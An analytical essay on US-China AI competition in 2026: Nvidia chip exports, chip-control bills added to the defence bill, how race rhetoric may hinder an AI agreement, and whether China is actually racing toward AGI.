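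Beijing was the main obstacle. It restricted H200 imports in order to reduce China's reliance on American technology, and Reuters reported that about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong waiting for its approval. (This is hard to square with Nvidia's sales figure. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion would be $4,000 each, far below the normal price, so perhaps buyers had not yet paid for most of them.)

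The episode counts against the Sacks strategy, which aims to make China dependent on American chips and so needs the Chinese government to tolerate that dependence. It doesn't fully vindicate withholding the chips either. If Beijing would rather leave H200s in a warehouse than rely on them, it must think it can manage without them, so withholding them would hurt China less than the hawks suppose. Chinese companies seem to disagree with their government, since several of the largest each obtained about 10,000 of the chips anyway.

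### Three bills to take the decision away from the president

The executive branch made all of these changes, from the H20 reversal to the H200 licences, without a vote in Congress. Three bills would write stricter limits into law.

The AI OVERWATCH Act deals with the chips themselves. Mast sponsored it in the House, where his committee approved it overwhelmingly in January 2026, and Jim Banks has championed it in the Senate. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, the version negotiators settled on would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in foreign data centres, a provision that Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supported.

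For other advanced chips, including the H200, the act would give Congress 30 days to block a licence. Congress has a similar power over foreign arms sales, but it has proved weak because the president can veto a resolution of disapproval. The 30-day review would probably do more to make sales public than to stop them. The 18-month ban is firmer, but Nvidia already has a successor to Blackwell, called Vera Rubin, so by the middle of 2028 the ban could be covering chips that are well behind the best.

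The Chip Security Act, Tom Cotton's chip-tracking bill, is meant to catch smuggling. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the House version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–0. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. Exporters would have to tell the government if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

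One possible way to check a chip's location is for a server in a known place to send it a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. This can show that a chip registered in Singapore is not in Beijing, though it cannot give an address. Auditors could also visit the data centre periodically and count the chips.

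Commerce would choose among these methods, and the choice matters. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic inspections need not be unannounced, so a smuggler with a few days' warning could move or replace the evidence. Rehman also thinks a year is far too long to wait. Rehman is a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, but the criticism of inspections seems sound, and it is the reason nuclear inspectors value short-notice visits.

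The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill from Pete Ricketts, covers chipmaking machines. China cannot yet build the best ones, and it buys many from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The act would tell the Commerce and State departments to persuade allied governments to match American restrictions. If an ally did not do so within 150 days, the United States would apply its own rules to that ally's companies.

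This is the most coercive of the three bills, and it targets American allies. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to allow servicing with American permission. Such complex machines need regular maintenance, so the permission requirement could matter as much as the ban on sales.

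### Into the defence bill

A year earlier, Banks had tried to pass the GAIN AI Act as part of the NDAA. The Senate's version included it, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators dropped it. At the December 2026 hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the bill.

Supporters of the three new bills also chose to put them into the NDAA. That plan was public by July 2026, when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the NDAA, but the Senate's had only got through committee.

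The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders in a September letter to leave Cotton's bill out of the NDAA. It argued that tracking would convince foreign customers they could not trust American products. Roll Call reported that Anthropic was a notable exception to the industry's opposition. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, made a conservative case for keeping the chip measures out.

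The worry about customers' trust is reasonable, but Nvidia weakened it on 30 November by announcing that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

By then the affair that led to Huang's brief resignation had changed the politics of the bills. Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, the old company of former Singapore executive Alice Huang, and its handling of smuggling became front-page news just as negotiators were settling the text. The suspicion that Alice Huang has ties to Chinese intelligence remains an allegation, and Jensen Huang denies that Nvidia violated export controls.

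Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, was the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that Scott had never signalled support for the bills before. The scandal may well explain his decision, though the bills had wide support before it broke.

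The three bills were not yet law as of 4 December. Negotiators expected to release the final text within days, and neither chamber had voted on it.

The White House's position is less clear. In September, when Schumer accused Trump of giving away export controls, a White House spokesman replied that the administration ran "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". Trump has also supported Huang. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump phoned Huang twice while Huang was away from Nvidia, and that Vice President JD Vance offered the board assurances from officials about Huang's return. To stop the chip measures now, Trump would have to get them removed from the defence bill, as in 2025, or veto the whole bill. He vetoed an NDAA in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him.

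### How deep does the agreement go?

Export controls suit both parties unusually well. They cost the Treasury little and don't require Republicans and Democrats to settle any of their arguments about regulating AI at home. Republicans can present the controls as tough on Beijing, while Democrats can present them as tough on a very rich company and on Trump. At the December hearing, Scott promised that "profit will never come before patriotism", language that would also suit a Democrat such as Elizabeth Warren. AI-risk advocates have lobbied for the bills too, for different reasons.

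Yet the Chip Security Act dates from May 2025. It took ten months to win a unanimous vote in one committee and another eight to win final approval for inclusion in the NDAA. A committee vote lets members look firm without quarrelling with the president, as long as the bill goes no further. Supporters of the GAIN AI Act could not keep it in the defence bill when Trump's White House worked against it. The new measures reached the final stage only after Trump's party had lost both houses and Nvidia was in disgrace.

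The bills show that members agree China should not have Blackwell chips but have not agreed to ban the H200. Under the negotiated text, the H200 could still be sold case by case, subject to the 30-day review. Congress has so far left Trump's H200 policy in place.

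## How could the shared frame make an AI agreement harder?

The China-competition frame could make an AI agreement harder in four ways. It makes talking to Beijing politically risky, leaves a president with fewer concessions to offer, encourages Congress to cut off contact between scientists, and weakens the domestic rules that an agreement would build on. The limits on contact have the best-documented effects, because particular projects ended or shrank under them. These obstacles don't rule out an agreement, since Washington and Beijing still reached AI understandings in 2024 and 2026.

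### The political cost of talking to China

On 29 April 2026 Bernie Sanders held a panel at the Capitol on the danger AI poses to human survival. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) describes the livestreamed discussion with MIT physicist Max Tegmark and University of Montreal AI researcher David Krueger. The Chinese scholars Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University joined online. Sanders called for dialogue between the United States and China and warned that competition could lead humanity to "lose control" of AI, but nobody on the panel could commit a government to anything.

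Critics began attacking Sanders before the panel started. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused him of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, wrote that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table". Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, said that Chinese propagandists were trying to turn Americans against data centres and that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it", as Transformer reported.

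Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, was more careful. He told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but found them overstated, and that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries" in discussing them. He had some grounds for this, since Xue chairs an expert committee on AI governance that China's science ministry backs, and Zeng has ties to it. But a Chinese scholar with no such ties would have little chance of influencing Chinese policy, so Sobolik's rule would exclude the people most worth talking to.

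The panel's named critics were Republicans, conservative commentators and people from the technology industry. Fox News also quoted a Democrat, Mark Warner of Virginia, using the word "idiocy", but he had said it weeks earlier about Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centres. So the episode doesn't show that someone who talks to China gets attacked by both parties. When Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September, the criticism came from Democrats such as Chuck Schumer, and it was about chips rather than AI safety. It seems that whoever deals with Beijing can expect the other party to attack them over China.

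It is much harder to tell whether such attacks deter anyone. They didn't deter Sanders, who later proposed a ban on superintelligence, but he has a safe seat and a long record of unpopular positions. A House member from a competitive district might well decide to keep quiet and would be unlikely to say so publicly. Responsible Statecraft called Sanders the only prominent politician then asking for serious international cooperation on the danger. Fear of attack could explain why others weren't asking for it, but so could sincere distrust of China like Richard Blumenthal's.

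A president can avoid much of this political damage. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that when asked about his critics, Sanders himself said that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down too. Fifteen days after the panel, Bessent told CNBC that American and Chinese delegations were discussing AI guardrails in Beijing. Republicans in Congress did not revolt, and James Lankford welcomed the talks. Voters tend to trust a known hawk not to give too much away, which is why Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could visit Mao Zedong in 1972 at less political risk than a liberal Democrat would have faced.

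The shared frame therefore mostly hurts people outside the administration, such as members of Congress, academics and AI-risk advocates. They can't sign agreements, but they often work out the ideas that officials later use. At the unofficial Pugwash conferences, American and Soviet scientists discussed how to verify a nuclear test ban while their governments were still arguing about it. If politicians treat a similar meeting on AI as disloyal, governments may start negotiations less prepared.

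### Fewer concessions to offer

The political scientist Robert Putnam explained in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) how a negotiation can fail even when both leaders want a deal. He described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which each leader bargains with the other leader and also with the people at home whose consent the deal needs, such as legislators, ministries and party allies. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the range of deals those people would accept. The two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

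A law can remove the overlap between the terms each side would accept. Suppose China would limit its most advanced AI systems if the United States loosened its chip controls, with the loosening scored from 0 (no change) to 10 (no controls). China needs at least 4 and the US president would accept up to 6, so any score from 4 to 6 would suit both.

Now suppose Congress passes a statute capping relief at 2. The president is still willing to give 6 but can deliver only 2, and China still needs 4. No deal is possible, even though both leaders want one.

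If China's minimum was instead 1 all along, a deal is still possible under the statute, and its terms are better for the United States. The range of possible deals narrows from 1 to 6 without the statute to 1 to 2 with it. If the two sides split the range down the middle, the relief the United States gives falls from 3.5 to 1.5.

| China's minimum | Possible deals without the statute | Possible deals with a cap of 2 |
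|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 to 6 | None |
| 1 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 2 |

The economist Thomas Schelling made this second point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A negotiator who visibly cannot concede more may get a better bargain, because the other side has to accept what is offered or get no deal. A president constrained by Congress can truthfully tell Xi that it will not allow further concessions.

But Congress would have to set the cap without knowing China's minimum. China has good reason to exaggerate that minimum, and members of Congress who are competing to look tough have little reason to set the cap generously. The record of such tactics isn't very encouraging either. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993) tested Putnam's theory against case studies. Peter Evans, who drew the studies together, concluded that leaders rarely tied their own hands on purpose and seldom gained much when they did.

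In a 1972 trade agreement, the Nixon administration promised the Soviet Union normal tariffs and access to American credit. In December 1974, Congress made the tariffs conditional on freer emigration, mainly for Soviet Jews, and limited new government-backed credit to $300 million over four years. Moscow renounced the agreement in January 1975. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, although much of the fall came before the new laws. The senators behind the measures had hoped to get more from Moscow, and seem to have overestimated what it would accept.

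It isn't clear which row of the table describes China today, because China's minimum must depend on what America asks for. For small undertakings, that minimum seems to be zero. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent raised the idea with Chinese officials on 20 September and that the proposal didn't include chip controls. Trump and Xi agreed on an alert system within days, and no chip statute could have stopped them because chip controls weren't part of the proposal.

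Beijing would surely want a great deal in return for a promise to hold back its best AI systems, though it might not ask for chips, since it has itself been restricting imports of Nvidia's H200. American negotiators could instead offer lower tariffs or something unrelated to trade. A law restricting chip exports removes one kind of concession, so it would hurt negotiations most if chips were what China wanted most. The bills now before Congress would leave the president some room to bargain even over chips, because they would not ban the H200.

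If Bessent is right, this effect would run in the opposite direction. In May he said that it was "of utmost importance" for America to keep its AI lead, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because of that lead, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). In the example, American strength would lower China's minimum. That is plausible, but Bessent was defending his own government's policy and offered no evidence about Chinese motives.

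Bessent's position on new chip laws is that "the proper chip restrictions are in place," as he said in a November interview covered by PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The administration may simply want Nvidia to sell more chips. But an official who expects to bargain with China also has good reason to prefer rules that the president can change.

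### Cutting off contact

Before governments can agree on limits, someone has to work out what to measure and how to check it. Scientists usually do this work, and three times since the late 1990s Washington has restricted their contact with China. A bill from 2025 would do the same for AI. Only one of these four is a law now in force that directly bars cooperation, but Congress played a part in all of them.

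The most serious loss came in the late 1990s. America's nuclear weapons laboratories had begun an exchange programme with their Chinese counterparts in the mid-1990s, covering how to guard and account for nuclear material, control sensitive exports and verify arms control agreements. In July 1998, at an institute in Beijing, the two sides demonstrated a system for protecting and tracking nuclear material.

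A House select committee led by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, was by then investigating China's acquisition of American military technology. Its five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously approved a report, published in May 1999, that accused China of stealing design information on America's most advanced nuclear warheads. The laboratory exchanges ended, and that October Congress suspended most visits to the weapons laboratories by citizens of China and other "sensitive" countries until the government certified new security measures.

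This was safety work, meant to stop nuclear material from going missing. Cooperation on civilian nuclear security resumed in the 2000s and led to a joint training centre that opened near Beijing in 2016, but contact between the weapons laboratories never fully recovered.

The Cox report was probably not the only reason the exchanges ended. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, less than three weeks before the report came out, and China suspended its arms control talks with Washington in protest. The exchanges might have ended even without the report. American intelligence agencies agreed with the Cox committee that China had obtained classified information about nuclear weapons by spying, although scholars at Stanford found many errors in the committee's account.

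In 2011, Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who oversaw NASA's budget, inserted a clause in a spending law that barred NASA and the White House science office from using federal money to cooperate bilaterally with China. Congress has renewed the clause, known as the Wolf Amendment, in some form every year since.

The amendment ended most prospects of joint missions. It also had effects that Wolf had not intended, because officials who fear breaking a law often forbid more than it does. In 2013 NASA officials turned away Chinese scientists who wanted to attend a conference on planets outside the solar system. NASA let them apply after Wolf wrote to the agency to explain that his law did not cover such meetings.

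Safety work fared better. Later versions of the amendment allow cooperation if NASA first certifies to Congress that the work carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology. In 2021, when both countries had spacecraft orbiting Mars, NASA and the Chinese space agency exchanged orbital data to avoid a collision. The amendment did not stop this urgent project, but it may have prevented other safety projects that nobody got as far as proposing.

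John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, met Chinese officials in 2011 despite the ban. Congress's auditors found that the White House science office, which he led, had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not constitutionally stop the president's representatives from conducting diplomacy. If that is right, a similar ban on AI contacts would hardly affect a summit, but it could still prevent government scientists from doing the technical work afterwards.

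The case closest to AI is the science and technology agreement that Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in January 1979. Government agencies from the two countries did joint research under it, including a large study in China which showed that taking folic acid around the time of conception prevents serious birth defects. By 2023 House Republicans were urging the Biden administration to let the agreement expire. The administration extended it twice for six months, let it lapse in August 2024 and signed a narrower version that December.

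The new version covers basic research between governments and excludes critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. It is hard to identify an AI safety project that this exclusion ended, because the two governments had barely begun to work together on AI safety, but it removed the most obvious place to start one. A month earlier, Biden and Xi had agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the administration was evidently willing to discuss AI risk with China while keeping the two countries' AI research separate.

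Josh Hawley's proposal went much further. On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, he introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would ban AI imports from China and AI exports to it, and bar Americans from doing AI research in China or with a wide range of Chinese institutions. Wilful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

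Hawley's bill has not become law, but its wording was broad enough to ban joint research on making AI safer. In 2024, for example, Xue Lan and the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley for the journal Science. The bill might have allowed a policy paper like that, but it probably would have banned joint experiments on the same risks. Yet Hawley takes those risks seriously, as his later bill with Blumenthal on AI testing shows.

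Supporters of such bans can fairly say that safety research is difficult to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as a way to make AI follow people's intentions, but it also made chatbots far more useful and profitable. A Chinese laboratory that learned the method from an American safety researcher would also have gained a commercial advantage. This is a good reason to review what researchers share, but it doesn't justify a blanket ban, because some safety work, such as agreeing on what counts as a serious incident, gives away very little. The certification NASA uses seems a better model than Hawley's bill.

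### Weaker rules at home

AI companies often cite China when they argue against regulation, and this could also affect diplomacy. Private companies build most advanced AI, so a president can promise that American companies will test their models or limit their training only if the companies agree or the law lets the government make them.

In 2024, for example, opponents of California's SB 1047 used competition with China as an argument against it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote the bill to make developers test their most powerful models for severe dangers before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

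The China argument may not have been decisive in Newsom's veto. He did not mention China in his veto message, and objected instead that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

The argument failed more clearly in Congress. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters warned that without it America might lose the race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. But the companies still make the argument. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $100 million and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

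Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, makes the fullest case against this way of thinking in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri rejects the three assumptions behind it: that speed creates a lasting lead, that regulation slows companies down a great deal, and that the speed gained by deregulating makes a country safer on balance.

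His main evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He argues that clear regulation can help companies by reducing uncertainty about what they are liable for. He also thinks racing makes countries less safe, because it spreads tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons and encourages developers to release systems they cannot control.

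A China hawk could draw the opposite conclusion from the same gap, arguing that if America is only a few months ahead, it can't accept rules that would slow it down by a few months. That would make sense if a short lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage. Otherwise, Abiri is right that governments are giving up safety for very little. His evidence on regulation is weaker than his evidence on leads, since much of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules rather than AI.

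Abiri adds that competition reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". Competition has sometimes prevented even those declarations. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that authoritarian governments were misusing AI. The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China signed. Britain also declined, so rivalry with China can't be the only possible reason for refusing.

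The alert system of 2026 is more practical than a statement of principle, but it places no limits on anyone. Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An administration can offer both alerts and best practices without new domestic laws. But a government can pass on a warning about an AI incident only if it hears about it, so the alert system depends on what American companies are required to report or choose to report.

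Domestic rules can also create support for an agreement. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-depleting CFCs in 1978. By 1986 American chemical companies expected further rules at home and supported international limits, which would also bind their foreign competitors. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. AI companies that face few rules at home have less reason to ask for an agreement that would impose rules on everyone.

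Still, the domestic rules don't have to come before the treaty. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and ratified it in 1997, but Congress did not pass the law that opened American chemical plants to international inspectors until 1998. An AI treaty could likewise lead to rules that Congress would not have passed on its own. But like the convention, it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a shared fear of falling behind China would hurt its chances most at that stage.

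### "China won't stop"

In September 2026, the argument against domestic rules became an argument against slowing down at all. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him. Trump rejected the idea the next day, saying the United States had to keep its lead over China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

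Bessent had already said on 8 September that if the Chinese "were to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter", as *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports. Together, the two men's remarks amount to the familiar argument that America cannot pause because China will not.

This argument gives America a reason not to pause alone, but it doesn't apply if China pauses too. If both countries slowed down equally and each could verify that the other was doing so, America would keep its lead. Anyone who opposes a pause only because China would carry on should therefore want to know whether China would agree to one and how America could verify that it was complying.

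Some supporters of the race hope to reach superintelligence first and gain lasting dominance. They would lose something from even a perfectly verified pause, so a Chinese promise would not satisfy them. Others would accept a pause in principle but doubt that anyone could verify it. Inspectors can count chips in a known data centre, but it is much harder to find a hidden one or to tell what a company is using its chips for. Their doubt is reasonable, and the way to settle it is to work on verification, preferably with Chinese scientists.

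Bessent's other remarks suggest that he doesn't object to slower AI development as such. On 15 September he told a House committee that AI companies could "stop any time they want to", according to Houston radio station KTRH's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time* (2026). In early October he repeated that America could not lose its lead, but also said the companies "should slow down" (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026). If American companies slowed down voluntarily, China would catch up just as fast as if a law had forced them to. So Bessent seems to object mainly to the government imposing a slowdown, and competition with China doesn't explain that objection.

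China has not offered a pause. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that its foreign ministry pushed back against the American executives' proposal that September and warned against "fear-mongering". Forlini (2026) found in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that experts doubted either leader was interested. Beijing has reason to be reluctant, because an equal slowdown would keep China behind for as long as it lasted. It would probably want something in return for accepting one, but the chips that would help it catch up are what Congress is most determined to withhold.

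## Is there a race with China, and can talk of one create it?

Chinese companies compete hard with American ones in AI, and several of them say they want to build AGI. But there is little public evidence that China's government is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate other countries. Talk of a race could still start one by convincing each government that the other is racing. The evidence that American talk has already changed China's behaviour is mostly anecdotal.

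### The claim in dispute

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the belief behind a race to superintelligence the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, which will let a country with a small lead keep widening it. The leader's AI will then invent new weapons and defences, until the leader can disarm its rivals with little harm to itself. The doctrine also assumes that the leader will keep control of its own AI.

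Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who was already worried about race rhetoric in 2017, accepts that the US and China are rivals in AI. But he rejects the story that China is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls that story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

### The evidence that Beijing is not racing

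Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, wrote *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* for The Wire China in 2025. They argued that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that its top leaders had not made AGI a national target. They saw no sign of a Manhattan-type project. In their view, the race to AGI was between American companies.

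China's official plans fit this account. The AI+ Initiative, launched in August 2025, aims to get factories, schools, hospitals and laboratories to use AI. Yi-Ling Liu points out in Transformer that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention general AI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. The usual Chinese term for AGI can equally mean "general-purpose AI", so even this mention is less dramatic in Chinese than in English. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise found Chinese officials focused on spreading AI through the economy in forms they could monitor and steer.

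Beijing's actions on chips are better evidence of whether it is racing than its written statements. Chinese companies have only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, by Kahl's figures, so a government trying to win a race to superintelligence would have good reason to gather their chips into one programme. Liu reports no concerted move to do so. Beijing's limits on H200 imports would also be strange if it thought a lead of a few months could decide who dominates the world.

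China also spends much less on AI than the United States. Liu compares the roughly $2 billion raised by the Chinese developer Zhipu with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair, because China's largest technology companies are much richer than Zhipu, which is a start-up. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend more than $50 billion over three years on AI and cloud computing. But that is only about $17 billion a year. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the 2026 AI spending announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion.

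China's low spending may partly reflect a shortage of chips and money rather than a lack of interest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese labs with so few advanced chips. If the shortage is the main reason, Chinese priorities could change once chips were available. The people making this case also rely a good deal on one another's work. Liu's article draws on a paper she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues cite both of them. The Wire China essay dates from September 2025, before much of the evidence on the other side appeared.

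### What Chinese laboratories say they want

For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) questioned a dozen specialists and concluded that the old certainty that China was not pursuing AGI "is weakening". One reason was a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May, which showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American think tank, told Thompson that Moonshot, another leading lab, had the same goal. He added that other Chinese companies were telling investors about recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), which is the first step in the dominance doctrine.

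More such statements followed in the autumn. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes a paper by 35 Chinese researchers that sets out five levels of self-improving AI. Li's *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), considers self-improvement a critical path to AGI, though he warned that it would create new risks for human oversight. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

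Chinese companies and researchers now aim to build AGI too, but the Chinese state does not share that aim, and wanting to build AGI is different from wanting to dominate the world with it. According to the LessWrong post, Chinese companies now seem to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. If they are right, no country would suddenly pull far ahead of its rivals, although the recent papers on self-improvement seem closer to the American view.

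China's government could also come to share the companies' view, as happened in Washington, where ideas about AGI spread from researchers and AI companies to senior officials within a few years. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, told Thompson that AI was now "far and away" the technology China's leaders cared about most, even though they valued it mainly for what it could do for other industries.

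### Close models, copied models and military AI

China hawks can also point to how close Chinese models are to American ones. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in late 2025, nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, according to Brookings, probably with far less computing power. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. By early 2026, developers were uploading more new models built on Chinese ones than on American ones.

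These figures show that China competes very well, especially for users, but not that it is seeking sole possession of a decisive technology. Giving the models away would make little sense if it were. The companies could stop publishing their best models at any time, but for now they are helping everyone else keep up.

Some of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar attempts. Brookings thinks distillation is probably only part of the explanation, since Chinese labs also publish real innovations that American AI leaders recognise.

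Distillation is evidence of how badly Chinese labs want to keep up. But a lab that learns from a rival's model depends on the rival staying ahead. Chorzempa says Chinese labs see themselves as "fast followers" that can borrow American safety work as well. If so, an American pause would let them catch up, but they might then find it harder to keep improving as fast.

China wants AI for its armed forces. Its 2019 defence white paper predicted that warfare would become "intelligent", and Drexel writes in *Promethean Rivalry* that China and the United States both see AI as potentially decisive for future military advantage, in everything from logistics to autonomous weapons. This rivalry would continue even if nobody believed in superintelligence, because a military can gain a great deal from AI that guides drones or finds targets, and its rivals have good reason to respond.

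Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, makes the fullest argument for racing. He says the race is "unavoidably already underway" and blames China's "diplomatic intransigence" for the poor prospects of cooperation. He argues that if China will not help set rules, even a balance between the two countries would be dangerous, because both would lower their standards. He also thinks China's weak safety culture is probably the largest source of catastrophic risk. He concludes that the United States should extend its lead as far as possible.

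Beijing's record gives Drexel some support. In July 2024, for example, China suspended nuclear arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. But he was writing early in Trump's second term, before the AI understandings of 2026, and other governments were also avoiding cooperation. The Wire China notes that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist.

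Some of the disagreement is about what "race" means. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. That can be true even if Beijing has no plan to reach superintelligence first. The public evidence suggests that China is racing to keep up with American AI and to spread its own, while some of its companies are trying to reach AGI. It doesn't show a state programme to win decisive dominance, though that conclusion warrants less confidence than it did a year ago.

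### How a belief can start a race

A simple invented game shows how talk of a race might matter. Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to develop AI cautiously or to race. Each gets 3 points if both are cautious and 1 if both race. If only one races, the cautious country gets 0, and the outcome of the game depends on how much the racing country gets in that case.

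| A country's choice | Its payoff if the other is cautious | Its payoff if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 3 | 0 |
| Race, when racing alone pays 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Race, when racing alone pays 2 | 2 | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 4, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *Against racing to AGI* presents the usual argument for racing as a game of this kind. Talk of a race makes no difference here, because the countries would race anyway.

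Now suppose racing is dangerous even for a country that does it alone, because it might lose control of its own AI. That cuts the payoff from racing alone to 2. The best choice then depends on *p*, the chance that the other country races. Caution has an average payoff of 3 × (1 − *p*), and racing has an average payoff of 2 × (1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Caution is better whenever *p* is below one half.

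If a government puts the chance that its rival is racing at 40 percent, caution has an expected value of 1.8 and racing 1.6, so it stays cautious. If speeches, lobbying and newspaper articles persuade it that the chance is 60 percent, caution has an expected value of 1.2 and racing 1.4, so it races. Even if the rival had been cautious all along, it would then have a good reason to race once it saw the first government racing, and this would make the first government's false belief true.

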